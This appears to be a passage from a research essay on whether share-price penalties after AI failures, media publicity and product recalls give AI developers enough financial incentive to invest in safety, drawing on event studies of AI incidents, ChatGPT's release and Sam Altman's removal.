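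Small reactions of this kind could change the firm's decision. In the base example, $500 million of the harm already returns to the firm, and it would have to lose another $500 million per failure before the precaution pays. If 500 engineers left after a failure, replacing them at $1 million each would cost the firm that much. Investors with social aims could have a larger effect. If their refusal to hold the shares permanently raised the $2 trillion company's required return from 5% to 5.01%, its value would fall by about $4 billion. Other investors would limit the effect by buying the shares as they became cheaper.

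The pollution studies measure only some of these channels directly, namely fines, damages and clean-up costs. They measure the effects of departing staff, boycotts and disapproving investors only together, as part of the share loss that legal costs don't explain, and on average that remainder is too small to distinguish from zero. Losses of the size in the example would be too small to detect anyway. Flammer (2013) studied how share prices responded to news about companies' treatment of the environment from 1980 to 2009, as public concern grew. But an abnormal return on such news reflects both expected fines and investors' own values, so it can't isolate the influence of investors with social aims.

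Companies' behaviour suggests that they worry most about people who can cost them money. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases from before and after serious violations such as oil spills. Companies did more to improve their reputations after a violation, but these efforts usually didn't benefit the people harmed. Companies aimed them at consumers, whatever the violation.

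### Which AI failures return to the firm

In the simplest case, an AI system gives a paying client a wrong answer. The client bears the harm, but if they notice the mistake they can demand a refund or change supplier, so much of the loss returns to the developer.

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car may not be a customer, but the company can still lose money as a result. The victim is easy to identify and can sue, and a regulator may be able to take the cars off the road. Passengers may also conclude that a car that failed to detect a pedestrian could fail to detect a lorry. An AI failure that hurts a stranger often exposes a fault in the product that customers use, whereas toxic waste in a sewer reveals little about the quality of a firm's plating. The pollution studies may therefore underestimate the market penalty for this kind of AI failure.

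That reasoning does not apply to the victim of a deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. If a user makes a sexual deepfake of a stranger, the system has done what its customer wanted, so other customers learn nothing bad about its quality. Blocking such requests might lose the developer sales. The victim may not know which company's model made the image, and may not have the money for a lawsuit. Unless the law makes the developer pay, or advertisers and business partners object, the developer bears very little of the loss.

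When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) breaks into another company's network, the victim is again an outsider, but it has lawyers and records of the damage. The developer's customers also have reason to worry, because they may have given the same agent access to their own systems. How much the developer loses depends partly on whether a court blames it or the client running the agent. If the agent also copied personal data, the people in those records may each have lost too little to make suing worthwhile, even if their combined loss is larger than the hacked company's.

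## The case that markets react to publicity

Both views so far depend on investors noticing a failure and working out what it will cost the firm. Sceptics doubt that investors notice most failures. Listed companies put out far more reports, filings and press releases than anyone can read, so a failure reported on the front page may lower a company's share price more than a worse one disclosed in a footnote.

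### What investors notice

Investors don't notice all public information, a problem economists call limited attention. In *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002) built a model in which each investor has only a certain probability of noticing a piece of public information. Investors who miss it value the share as before. Those who notice it could profit by trading against the others, but they limit their bets because they dislike risk, so the price settles between the two groups' valuations. Suppose a failure will eventually cost a $2 trillion company $60 billion, and 30% of investors notice. If the price is a simple average of all investors' valuations, the company's market value falls by $18 billion at first. It falls by the other $42 billion later, perhaps when the lost sales appear in the company's accounts.

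According to the research that Hirshleifer and Teoh review, people pay attention to concrete stories and anything that provokes emotion, and give too little weight to statistics. People also judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer is easier to recall than a table showing that a model gives the wrong dose in 0.2% of its answers about medicines, though the wrong doses may hurt many more people.

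Journalists decide much of what investors see, and coverage follows harm only loosely. Natural disasters are a convenient test because their deaths are recorded. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. They estimated that for every person a volcano kills, a drought must kill 40,000 to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar imbalance in 135 million articles from 123 countries, where earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much more coverage than floods and droughts. But coverage also rose strongly with the number of deaths. Coverage therefore seems to be a poor guide to the relative severity of different kinds of harm, though a better one for harms of the same kind.

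### Coverage without new facts

On a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about two drugs that had made tumours disappear in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small company developing them, had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52. *The Causal Impact of Media in Financial Markets* (Engelberg and Parsons, 2009) recounts how Huberman and Regev (2001) showed that almost nothing in the story was new. The journal *Nature* had published the findings more than five months earlier, and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the *Nature* article raised the price by 28%, while the front-page story raised it by more than 300%. EntreMed's finance chief attributed the second jump to greater awareness rather than new findings.

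The shares still closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks. Investors had either undervalued the research for five months or overvalued it afterwards, unless the front-page coverage itself improved the company's prospects, for example by making it easier to raise money. The case shows that publicity can move a share price a lot, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, and it concerned good news at a small company.

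In larger samples, the effect of coverage is hard to isolate because important events attract both more coverage and more trading. Engelberg and Parsons addressed this by comparing people who read different newspapers about the same event. They used the brokerage accounts of 15,951 households near 19 American cities from 1991 to 1996, when most people still read their local paper in print. The events were the quarterly earnings announcements of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. If the Houston paper reported an announcement and the Denver paper did not, any extra trading by Houston investors should be due to the coverage.

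Local newspaper coverage was associated with about 48% more local trading, probably partly because newspapers write about companies their readers already follow. When Engelberg and Parsons controlled for each city's usual interest in each company, and for anything particular to the announcement or to the city on that date, the estimate fell to 8%. Two further tests support a causal effect. Trading rose on the day the local paper ran the story, even when other cities' papers ran it a day earlier or later. The link between coverage and trading disappeared when hail, freezing rain or a blizzard had probably disrupted newspaper delivery.

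These results concern how much small investors traded. Both buying and selling rose, and Engelberg and Parsons say they cannot connect their findings to prices.

*Front-Page News* (Fedyk, 2024) connects publicity to market reactions using the Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service for finance professionals. Up to three articles at a time are pinned to the top of its news screen. Editors always pin the most important articles but pin those in the next category only if there is space, so two equally important articles can end up in different positions by luck. In the first ten minutes, pinned articles led to 240% more trading and 176% larger price movements than equally important articles that weren't pinned. Prices fully reflected the pinned articles within an hour, but took more than two days to reflect similar news lower on the screen.

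*Front Page News* (Fedyk, 2017), the working version of the same study, followed prices for longer. The pinned articles had moved prices by 0.34 percentage points more than the others after two days, 0.25 after five and 0.08 after fifteen, but the last two gaps were not statistically significant. The gap closed mainly because prices caught up with the less prominent news. If prices react to AI failures in the same way, a three-day event window would capture most of the loss from a front-page failure but might miss part of the loss from a less prominent one. But even the less prominent articles in this study were on a screen available to more than 300,000 professionals, and a failure that no journalist reports may never affect the price.

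### Rewarding the visible part of the job

If the penalty depends on publicity, the share price works like a pay scheme that measures only one part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse such schemes in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and one of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

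A simple version of the model has two tasks, and the worker receives

pay = fixed wage + a × measured result of task 1 + b × measured result of task 2.

The worker divides effort between the two tasks to maximize pay minus the cost of effort. That cost depends only on total effort, so an hour is equally tiring on either task, and the worker spends it on whichever pays more. If nobody can measure task 2, its incentive, b, is zero, and any increase in a, the incentive for task 1, draws hours away from task 2, however valuable task 2 is to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it. A fixed wage can be the best contract if the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

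For an AI developer, the two tasks might be preventing failures that make headlines and preventing dangerous ones that few people would ever hear about. An employer who sees effort going to the wrong task can cut the bonus that rewards it, but nobody can weaken the stock market's reaction to headlines. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could assign the less visible dangers to a team whose pay doesn't depend on the share price, although managers who watch that price would still set the team's budget.

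The argument also assumes that work on preventing insulting answers competes with work on preventing dangerous ones for the same people and money. When one test catches both kinds of answer, pressure from bad publicity improves both kinds of work.

### Hiding a failure or preventing it

A firm can also spend money on keeping failures from becoming public rather than on safety. Suppose a failure costs a developer $1.5 billion if it becomes public and nothing otherwise. If the yearly chance of a failure is 6% and 80% of failures become public, the expected penalty is 0.06 × 0.8 × $1.5 billion = $72 million a year.

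The developer can spend $10 million a year on hiding failures, such as by settling confidentially and limiting what staff may say, which cuts the chance of publicity from 80% to 40%. It can also take the $40 million precaution, which cuts the chance of failure to 2%.

| Choice | Expected penalty | Spending | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $72 million | $0 | $72 million |
| Hiding only | $36 million | $10 million | $46 million |
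| Precaution only | $24 million | $40 million | $64 million |
| Both | $12 million | $50 million | $62 million |

The precaution saves the firm $48 million in penalties and costs $40 million, a net gain of $8 million. Hiding failures saves only $36 million but costs just $10 million, a net gain of $26 million. Once the firm hides its failures, the precaution would save only $24 million, which is less than it costs. The chance of a failure therefore stays at 6%, and the public is no safer than before.

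A larger penalty would help, but concealment doubles the amount needed. If the developer could not hide failures, it would take the precaution whenever a public failure cost it more than $1.25 billion. If it can hide them, the threshold rises to $2.5 billion, and above that it would take the precaution and still hide failures.

Punishing the cover-up is more effective. If half of the failures that the developer kept out of the news came out later, the precaution alone would become the cheapest choice once each exposure cost more than $1.5 billion. Research on accounting fraud suggests that investors and customers punish firms severely for lying.

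Sceptics also predict that a developer would correct answers likely to be shared as screenshots before dangerous ones that few people see. The usual examples are the mistakes of Google's Bard and Gemini chatbots, discussed later. They think the developer would also have less reason to test, because a test that finds a danger creates a record that staff can leak and courts can demand, and publishing the result draws attention to a problem that might have gone unnoticed.

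In theory, a company should not benefit from staying silent, because investors would assume the worst. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a paper on companies that stop issuing earnings forecasts, gives investors' limited attention as one reason they might not do so.

A company that has to disclose bad news can still choose when to do it, and can pick a day full of other news to attract less attention. Researchers have looked for this tactic in announcements of data breaches. Companies also commonly delay other kinds of bad news. George Mason University's *‘Nothing to see here’* (2025) describes research on 35,330 company-years from 2003 to 2016. Min Shen, a co-author of the research, says that managers release good news quickly but hold back bad news until they have to disclose it in mandatory filings. Companies disclosed bad news sooner when short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the price),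 analysts and large shareholders watched them closely.

### When it makes sense to react to publicity

Defenders of the market reply that publicity is information about a firm's future profits. Customers and politicians read the same headlines as investors. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the American government was less likely to send relief to a foreign disaster that coincided with the Olympics or other big news, although the victims' needs were no smaller. Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee* summarizes the paper as finding that a disaster at the busiest time for news needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one at the quietest. If coverage affects regulators in a similar way, an investor who sees an AI failure lead the evening news has good reason to expect stricter rules.

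Some evidence suggests that investors connect AI news with regulation. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks by theme and measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the coverage of each theme. Only the misinformation theme was clearly linked to returns. The shares that moved most closely with it earned about half a percentage point a month more than those at the other extreme, after standard adjustments. But coverage of this theme peaked mainly because of policy news, such as the European Union's AI Act, rather than false answers by chatbots. The study concerns the return that investors require for bearing a risk common to many companies, so it can't show what one company loses after its own failure.

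Slower investors also get accurate information from news coverage. *The Media and the Diffusion of Information in Financial Markets* (Peress, 2013) found that trading fell by 12% on days when national newspapers were on strike, and its evidence suggested that newspapers normally spread the previous day's news. Coverage can also follow prices. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) notes that a company tends to attract more negative stories just after its share price falls sharply.

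Investors also don't believe everything that companies tell them. In the research that George Mason University describes, press releases accounted for 27% of the new information entering a company's share price in good years and 3% in bad ones. *Selective Publicity and Stock Prices* (Solomon, 2012) found that investor-relations firms won more coverage for their clients' good news than for bad news, which raised returns when the news came out. The same clients' shares did worse around earnings announcements, which left less room for spin. *A Theory of Financial Media* (2021) combines the two positions in a model where press coverage leads firms to manipulate their announcements more but still makes share prices more informative.

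The reply is a better defence of investors' judgment than of the incentives that result. In the worked example, a public failure costs the developer $1.5 billion, and hiding it is cheaper whether the loss comes from customers leaving or investors panicking. But a loss from panic is temporary, so managers who can wait have less reason to fear it.

### How to tell the two readings apart

Worse failures attract more coverage, so comparing famous failures with obscure ones can't show whether markets react to publicity or to severity. Researchers would need to compare failures of similar severity that received different amounts of coverage for unrelated reasons, such as an Olympic final on the same day. A busy day might distract investors as well as journalists, so they would also need a check like Fedyk's, which found that articles away from the top of the screen drew no stronger reaction at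 quiet times than at busy ones.

Suppose shares fall by 2% after the well-covered failures and by 0.5% after the others. Later price movements would help show why the falls differed. If the first group recovers to −0.5%, investors overreacted to the headlines. If the second group falls to −2%, which is closer to what Fedyk observed, investors had overlooked the less-covered failures. A lasting gap would suggest that the coverage itself harmed the companies, in which case lost customers or new regulation should show up in their later results.

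Such a study would need about 160 failures in each group for a gap of 1.5 percentage points after a month to be statistically significant, assuming shares as steady as those of the $2 trillion company. Researchers would also have to judge severity from something other than news reports, because a failure that journalists ignored would otherwise look mild.

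## What studies of AI failures and share prices have found

Researchers who study AI failures have generally had far too few cases to separate the effect of publicity from that of severity. Some have measured how share prices moved after a failure, and others have examined whether investors mark down the shares of badly managed companies before a failure occurs.

### 120 service failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost a larger share of their value than large ones, and recent failures caused larger losses than older ones. Accuracy failures lowered share prices the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

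A sample of 120 failures is large enough to detect a fairly small drop in share prices. If the failures are independent and the shares are as steady as those of the $2 trillion company in the earlier example, an average one-day loss of about 0.27% would be statistically significant. If the shares are as volatile as those of the average American listed company in Kothari and Warner's data, the loss would have to reach about 0.95%.

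The ranking of the four types is less certain, and types next to each other could easily be in the wrong order. If the failures were evenly divided, there would be only 30 of each type. The gap between two types would then have to be about 0.8 percentage points to be significant among very steady shares, and 2.7 points among shares of average volatility.

Small companies could have larger percentage losses even if investors judged them no more harshly than large ones. A failure that costs $50 million takes 5% off a company worth $1 billion but only 0.0025% off one worth $2 trillion. A small company may also sell little besides the product that failed.

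Recent failures may have cost more because companies now depend more on AI, so that a failure threatens more of their sales, or because investors expect stricter rules. The mix of cases could also have changed. If later failures happened more often at small companies, the average percentage loss would rise even if investors treated each kind of company as before.

A larger sample would help, but failures are hard to find in companies' own announcements. American companies report major events to the securities regulator on Form 8-K. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, found that about two-thirds of more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings were overwhelmingly positive. Researchers therefore rely mostly on press reports and incident databases.

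### Five financial firms

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a far larger loss, an average short-term CAR of −21.04% for five American banks and financial services firms that had AI incidents. The firms in Karpoff and colleagues' research on false accounts lost an average of 25% when the first sign of trouble emerged. If the figure for the five firms held generally, investors would consider an AI incident at a bank almost as serious as signs that its accounts were false.

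With only five firms, one disaster can account for nearly all of the average loss. If four firms had each lost 1.3% and the fifth had lost everything, the average loss would be exactly 21.04%, even though the typical loss would be 1.3%. That average would not differ significantly from zero.

Small samples also need a stricter test. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors assumes many observations, and with only five it rises to about 2.78. An average loss of 21.04% passes that test only if the standard deviation of the five losses is below about 17 percentage points. At 17 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average loss would run from about zero to 42%.

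Durongkadej and colleagues also found that financial firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flows than those without. The incidents may have harmed the firms, but financial trouble could also make incidents more likely. A struggling bank has less money for testing and may rush to adopt AI to cut costs.

The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. In an industry worth $3 trillion, that would be $3.9 billion, as much as a 13% fall at a $30 billion bank. Investors may suspect similar faults at other banks, or expect new rules for all of them. The bank at fault doesn't bear its rivals' losses, so those losses give it no extra reason to take care.

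### Three controversies at technology companies

*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, examined three controversies at large technology companies. In 2018, journalists reported that an Amazon hiring algorithm had marked down CVs containing terms associated with women. In 2019, users complained that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than men with the same assets. New York's financial regulator later found no evidence of discrimination. In 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had studied the dangers of language models.

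Over the event day and the day before it, the average abnormal return was +0.12% for the Amazon story, +0.70% for the Apple Card and −1.46% for Gebru's departure. Only the last was significant, and a gain of 1.23% followed the next day. Chinchankar found no evidence that the market discouraged companies from using biased AI.

Each of these figures is an average for the same ten technology companies, including Oracle, Nvidia and Tesla, so it doesn't isolate the company at fault. If Amazon alone had fallen by 5%, the average would have fallen by only 0.5%. The company at fault would have had to fall by more than 10% on its own to make the average significant.

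Chinchankar's thesis is weak evidence that investors ignore bias. Its one significant result, for Gebru's departure, is doubtful because the test treated the ten companies as independent. A correlation of just 0.1 between their abnormal returns would reduce that result from about 2.5 standard errors to 1.8, below the usual threshold. The thesis also dates the Apple Card story to 19 November 2019, more than a week after the complaints had spread on Twitter. When Chinchankar checked the method on Bill Gates's departure from Microsoft, it produced an average gain of 8.38% across the ten companies, far too much to attribute to one person leaving one of them.

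### Marking down shares before a failure

A share price may barely react to a failure because investors had already allowed for the risk. They could have learned about it from the company's annual report, where American companies list their main risks. Wang and Yen, in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, found that disclosing AI risks in these reports was associated with higher share values, which suggests that investors value a company's awareness of the risks.

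Another possibility is that companies with a lot to gain from AI are also more likely to warn about it. The warnings have also become less informative. Lee reports in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that more than 70% of S&P 500 companies list AI as a risk, up from 12% two years earlier. Lee adds that the warnings are inherently defensive and that companies often model them on those of their peers.

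Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, relied on outside ratings instead. They studied OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which drew investors' attention to the benefits and dangers of AI. If investors took the dangers seriously, shares in companies that manage risks badly should have done worse than shares in companies that manage them well.

To tell the two apart, Ceccarelli and Wang used environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from before the release. Rating firms base these scores on factors such as pollution, data privacy, product safety and board quality. The study leaves out technology companies, whose expected profits from AI could have obscured the effect of risk. Its results therefore apply to companies that adopt AI, such as retailers and manufacturers, and not to the developers of the leading models.

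### Why the worst-managed companies should lose most

In Ceccarelli and Wang's model, a company occasionally suffers a serious loss, such as a data breach or a discrimination lawsuit. The chance and size of that loss are

chance = basic chance + h × AI use × (1 − quality)²

size = basic loss + k × (1 − quality).

Quality here means how well the company manages social risks. Quality and AI use both run from 0 to 1. The values h and k set how much bad management matters. Suppose the basic chance is 1% a year, h is 8%, the basic loss is $2 billion and k is $4 billion. A company that uses AI as heavily as possible then faces the following risks.

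| Quality of risk management | Yearly chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst) | 9% | $6 billion | $540 million |
| 0.5 | 3% | $4 billion | $120 million |
| 1 (best) | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million |

Improving management from the worst level to the middle saves a company $420 million a year, but improving it from the middle to the best saves only another $100 million. Investors should therefore mark down the worst-managed companies heavily and make little distinction among the rest. Management matters less at companies that use little AI. The worst-managed company would lose an average of $108 million a year if it used a tenth as much AI.

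Bad management lowers the share price in two ways:

value = (normal yearly profit − average yearly loss) ÷ (ordinary required return + risk premium).

The risk premium is the extra return investors demand for holding a share that might suddenly lose a lot of value. In the model, it is proportional to the chance of the loss times the square of its size, so it is 81 times as high for the worst-managed company in the table as for the best.

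The premium is more debatable. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies can largely ignore a disaster that strikes one at random, so standard theory predicts little or no premium for such risks. A premium is more plausible if AI failures would hit many companies together, for example because they all use the same model.

### The two weeks after ChatGPT's release

The study covers about 1,830 American companies. Ceccarelli and Wang added up each company's abnormal returns from the trading day before the release to the tenth trading day after it. This total averaged −2.9% for the fifth of companies with the lowest ESG scores and +1.0% for the fifth with the highest.

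The gap shrank when Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for industry, size, debt, profitability and other characteristics, but the lowest-scoring fifth of companies still did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth. The other four fifths did not differ significantly from one another, which fits the model.

The link also depended on a company's exposure to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang counted a company as highly exposed if it was above the median on three measures: growth in the share of its staff with AI skills, how much of its employees' work generative AI could do, and the data it held. About 17% of companies qualified. Among them, having one of the lowest ESG scores was associated with an additional loss of 4.8 points. Among the rest, the score had no significant effect. This weakens the objection that ESG scores merely identify better companies, unless the advantages of those companies matter only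 when exposure to AI is high.

The effect took time to appear, as the estimates for different event windows show. A value of t above about 2 is significant.

| Event window | Difference in CAR for each ESG point | t |
|---|---|---|
| Day before to 1 day after | 0.23 points | 1.2 |
| Day before to 3 days after | 0.38 points | 1.7 |
| Day before to 5 days after | 0.52 points | 2.1 |
| Day before to 10 days after | 0.80 points | 2.8 |
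| Day before to 15 days after | 0.75 points | 2.7 |

A slow reaction is plausible, since few people understood on the first day how widely ChatGPT would spread. But a longer window captures more unrelated news. On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller interest rate rises and share prices jumped. The main window closed on the day of the Fed's next rate decision. Controls for debt and market sensitivity remove some of this influence, though perhaps not all. The link with ESG scores remained significant in a further test that allowed for shares moving together.

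The results also depend on whose ratings are used. The main analysis uses scores from the rating firm MSCI, and scores from S&P Global produced similar results. Scores from a third firm, Sustainalytics, showed no significant link until Ceccarelli and Wang applied a statistical correction for errors in the ratings.

ESG scores are only a rough proxy for how well a company manages AI. For each additional point in their score, companies were about one percentage point less likely to suffer a cyber attack or data breach in 2023 and 2024. This supports using the scores to judge data security, but it is weak evidence that they reflect whether a company's algorithms discriminate or its chatbots give false answers.

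Data security also had the clearest link to returns. A one-standard-deviation difference in companies' privacy and data security scores was associated with a 2.2-point difference in CAR, although fewer than half of the companies in the main analysis had such a score. Environmental and governance scores had no significant effect. By contrast, Shen's study of newspaper coverage found a clear link to returns only for misinformation. The two studies used different methods, and their results show little agreement on which AI risks investors care about.

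If investors do mark down badly managed companies in advance, managers have a reason to act before any failure occurs. At 5% interest, a precaution that costs $40 million a year forever is equivalent to spending $800 million today. If it moved a company from the lowest fifth to the middle and raised its value by 2.3%, it would pay for itself at any company worth more than about $35 billion. But the company would have to persuade the rating firm or investors that it had become safer, and publishing better policies might do that more cheaply than testing its systems.

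### Lower profits or higher risk

Investors could have marked down the low-scoring companies because they expected lower profits, or because they demanded a higher return for the risk. Ceccarelli and Wang looked for evidence of the first explanation in stock analysts' earnings forecasts. Between December 2022 and February 2023, analysts did not cut their forecasts for the next year, five years ahead or the long term any more for low-scoring companies than for others.

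This is weaker evidence against lower expected profits than it seems. The worst-managed company in the table has a 91% chance of avoiding a serious loss in a given year, so an analyst who forecasts an ordinary year would leave such a loss out, even if investors had allowed for it in the share price.

To examine the second explanation, Ceccarelli and Wang looked at put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall. If that price is far below today's, the option pays out only after a large fall. When these options become more expensive compared with ordinary ones, investors are paying more for protection against a large fall.

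The price of this kind of protection rose more for low-scoring companies than for high-scoring ones, but the difference was just short of significant at the usual 5% level. A second measure, calculated from a wider range of options, showed a significant shift, with investors beginning to attach more weight to large falls than to large gains at low-scoring companies. The typical difference was modest, at about 8% of the measure's average level before the release.

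Neither option measure changed significantly more at companies with high AI exposure and poor social scores. Ceccarelli and Wang point out that fewer companies have usable options data and that option measures are noisy. They also argue that AI risks could make protection more expensive at all badly managed companies but reduce the value mainly of those that use a lot of AI. Both explanations are reasonable, but the options evidence is still less specific to AI than the share price evidence.

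### The next two years

A higher risk premium is hard to treat simply as a punishment. The share price falls when investors first demand the premium, but the share should then earn more than others as long as no disaster occurs. Ceccarelli and Wang tested this by following two portfolios from January 2023 to December 2024. Each held shares in the lowest-scoring fifth of companies and short positions in the highest-scoring fifth.

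The portfolio of companies with high AI exposure gained about 55% over the two years. It earned a statistically significant 0.08% to 0.09% a day after adjustment for common influences on share returns. The portfolio with low AI exposure gained about 16%, mostly after the US presidential election in November 2024, and its adjusted return was close to zero.

The gain at the highly exposed companies is in the direction expected if investors had begun to require a higher return, but it is much too large for that explanation. When investors raise the return they require from a company with steady profits from 5% a year to about 5.3%, its value falls by 5%, and shareholders should then earn an extra 0.3 percentage points a year. The portfolio earned roughly 20 extra percentage points a year. If investors had required that much more, the shares would first have lost about four-fifths of their value.

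Ceccarelli and Wang caution against reading much into the size of the gain. Only 211 companies had high AI exposure, so each side of the portfolio held about 40, and the calculation ignores trading costs. The gain may reflect luck or something else the companies had in common. Investors may also have marked the shares down too far in December 2022, when AI was suddenly in the news, and corrected the mistake later, which would fit the view that markets react to publicity.

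### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

ChatGPT's release brought good news about AI's usefulness as well as reasons to worry. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore looked for an event that raised safety concerns without revealing anything new about what AI could do. They chose 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Press reports linked the decision to disagreements over safety, and Altman returned within five days.

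Companies with low ESG scores again did worse, but by less. From the day before the announcement to two days after it, shares in the lowest-scoring fifth fell 0.8 percentage points more than those in the middle fifth, a difference not quite significant at the 5% level. The link between ESG scores and returns was significant across all companies, and stronger among those with high AI exposure.

It is unclear why this event would hurt a badly managed retailer. Investors may have taken the board's decision as a sign that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, or that someone was willing to restrain it, which would reduce the risk. They may also have worried that companies using OpenAI's models would lose their supplier. The result adds some support to the study of ChatGPT's release, but it can't establish that safety concerns moved the shares.

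### How large the average penalty could be

A study of AI failures also has to allow for how investors react to AI news in general. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck) examined 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. It found a small but significant average abnormal return of −0.176% over three days, even though the announcements were not reports of failures. An average loss of 0.2% after an AI failure might therefore reflect doubts about AI spending more than the failure itself.

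The 120 service failures in Song and colleagues' study are the best guide to the average penalty. In a sample of that size, a loss would be detectable only if it were at least 0.3% for very steady shares or about 1% for shares of ordinary volatility. The five financial firms are too few to justify a higher estimate. Ceccarelli and Wang's results concern fear of future failures at companies with poor ratings, so they don't show how much an actual failure lowers share prices.

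None of these studies sets a firm upper limit on the share-price penalty. The British financial companies in Armour and colleagues' research lost an average of 2.6% of their market value when regulators announced that the companies had harmed customers or investors. An ordinary AI failure should rarely be worse news than proven misconduct, so an average penalty of more than about 3% would be surprising. For failures that become public, 0.3% to 3% is a reasonable working estimate.

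For the $2 trillion company, that range is $6 billion to $60 billion. The $40 million precaution in the earlier example pays off only if the company expects to lose more than $1 billion per failure. If only one failure in ten becomes public, the expected penalty is $600 million to $6 billion per failure, so the precaution may or may not pay off. The lower half of the range is more likely here, because large companies lose a smaller percentage of their value than small ones do.

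## What product recalls and crashes show

Economists have studied product recalls and air crashes since the 1980s, so they have many more cases than researchers who study AI failures. A recall also has a public date, a defect the manufacturer has identified, and a repair cost outsiders can estimate. If a carmaker recalls 500,000 cars at $200 per repair, the repairs cost $100 million. If the company then loses $1.2 billion of share value relative to the market, the other $1.1 billion must reflect lawsuits, lost customers or something else investors fear.

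This subtraction is harder for AI failures than for recalls. A developer can often patch software remotely at almost no cost per user, as Tesla did in December 2023 when it recalled about two million cars over their driver-assistance system. Investors can then learn little from the repair bill about how dangerous the defect was. AI defects also tend to be statistical. A developer whose model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts may only be able to make such answers rarer, whereas a mechanic can replace a faulty airbag. Developers also often share responsibility with the firms that use their models. When a bank's chatbot misleads a customer, the cause may be the developer's model, the bank's instructions to it, or both.

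### The dispute over car and drug recalls

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of drug and car recalls, an even higher ratio than in the research on false accounts. Rival manufacturers' shares also fell, perhaps because investors expected stricter regulation or thought buyers would trust the whole industry less.

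Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected the earlier study's data on cars and found little evidence of losses, either for the companies that recalled cars or for their rivals. Their paper did not cover the drug recalls.

The average recall has a small effect on the share price, so small problems in the data can change a study's result. In a study of 60 recalls at companies whose shares have daily noise of 1.5%, an average one-day loss of 0.38% would be statistically significant by the simplest test. If five of those recalls coincided with other bad news that took 5% off the share price, that news would lower the average by 0.42 percentage points, and the study would find a penalty even if investors had ignored every recall.

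The dispute also affects later work that relies on the original estimate. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* models a firm whose customers can't write a contract for quality. Customers infer from a recall that the firm made too little effort, so its product's price and the firm's value drop, then rise steadily until the next defect. Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of firm value. But the model takes the size of the share price reaction from event studies, so if Jarrell and Peltzman's ratio is too high, the 8.3% probably is too.

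Later studies of cars also suggest that recalls cause shareholders some loss. *Product Reliability and Firm Value* (Barber and Darrough, 1996) followed three American and three Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992. Recalls led on average to notable losses for shareholders, according to *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*, a summary from UC Davis, the researchers' university. The American companies recalled between 44% and 50% of the cars they sold. When recalls are that common, investors expect many of them, so the abnormal returns probably understate the full loss.

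Medical devices are a harder test of whether markets discipline firms, because a defective pacemaker can kill its user. Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, asked whether the financial consequences of recalls are severe enough to deter companies from selling hazardous devices, and found no statistically significant average market penalty. There may still be a penalty too small to detect, but a 0.04% loss at a $50 billion manufacturer is only $20 million, which would justify very little extra testing.

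The largest sample suggests that recalls lower share prices on average. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 recalls that American agencies announced between 1990 and 2014, and found significant negative abnormal returns around the announcements. The effects varied between industries. Rivals' shares rose in the short term, unlike in Jarrell and Peltzman's study.

If buyers respond to a defect by switching to a competitor, the careless company falls behind and has a strong reason to avoid the next one. That reason is weaker if buyers distrust the whole industry, because competitors suffer too. A chatbot's false answers could cause either reaction.

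Managers may not notice even a real average loss. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, examined shareholder losses under several assumptions about how managers think, not just the assumption that they respond to the average. Suppose recalls lower share prices by 0.5% on average and daily noise is 1.5%. The share will still beat its benchmark on 37% of recall days. A manager who remembers a few of those days could easily conclude that investors don't care about recalls.

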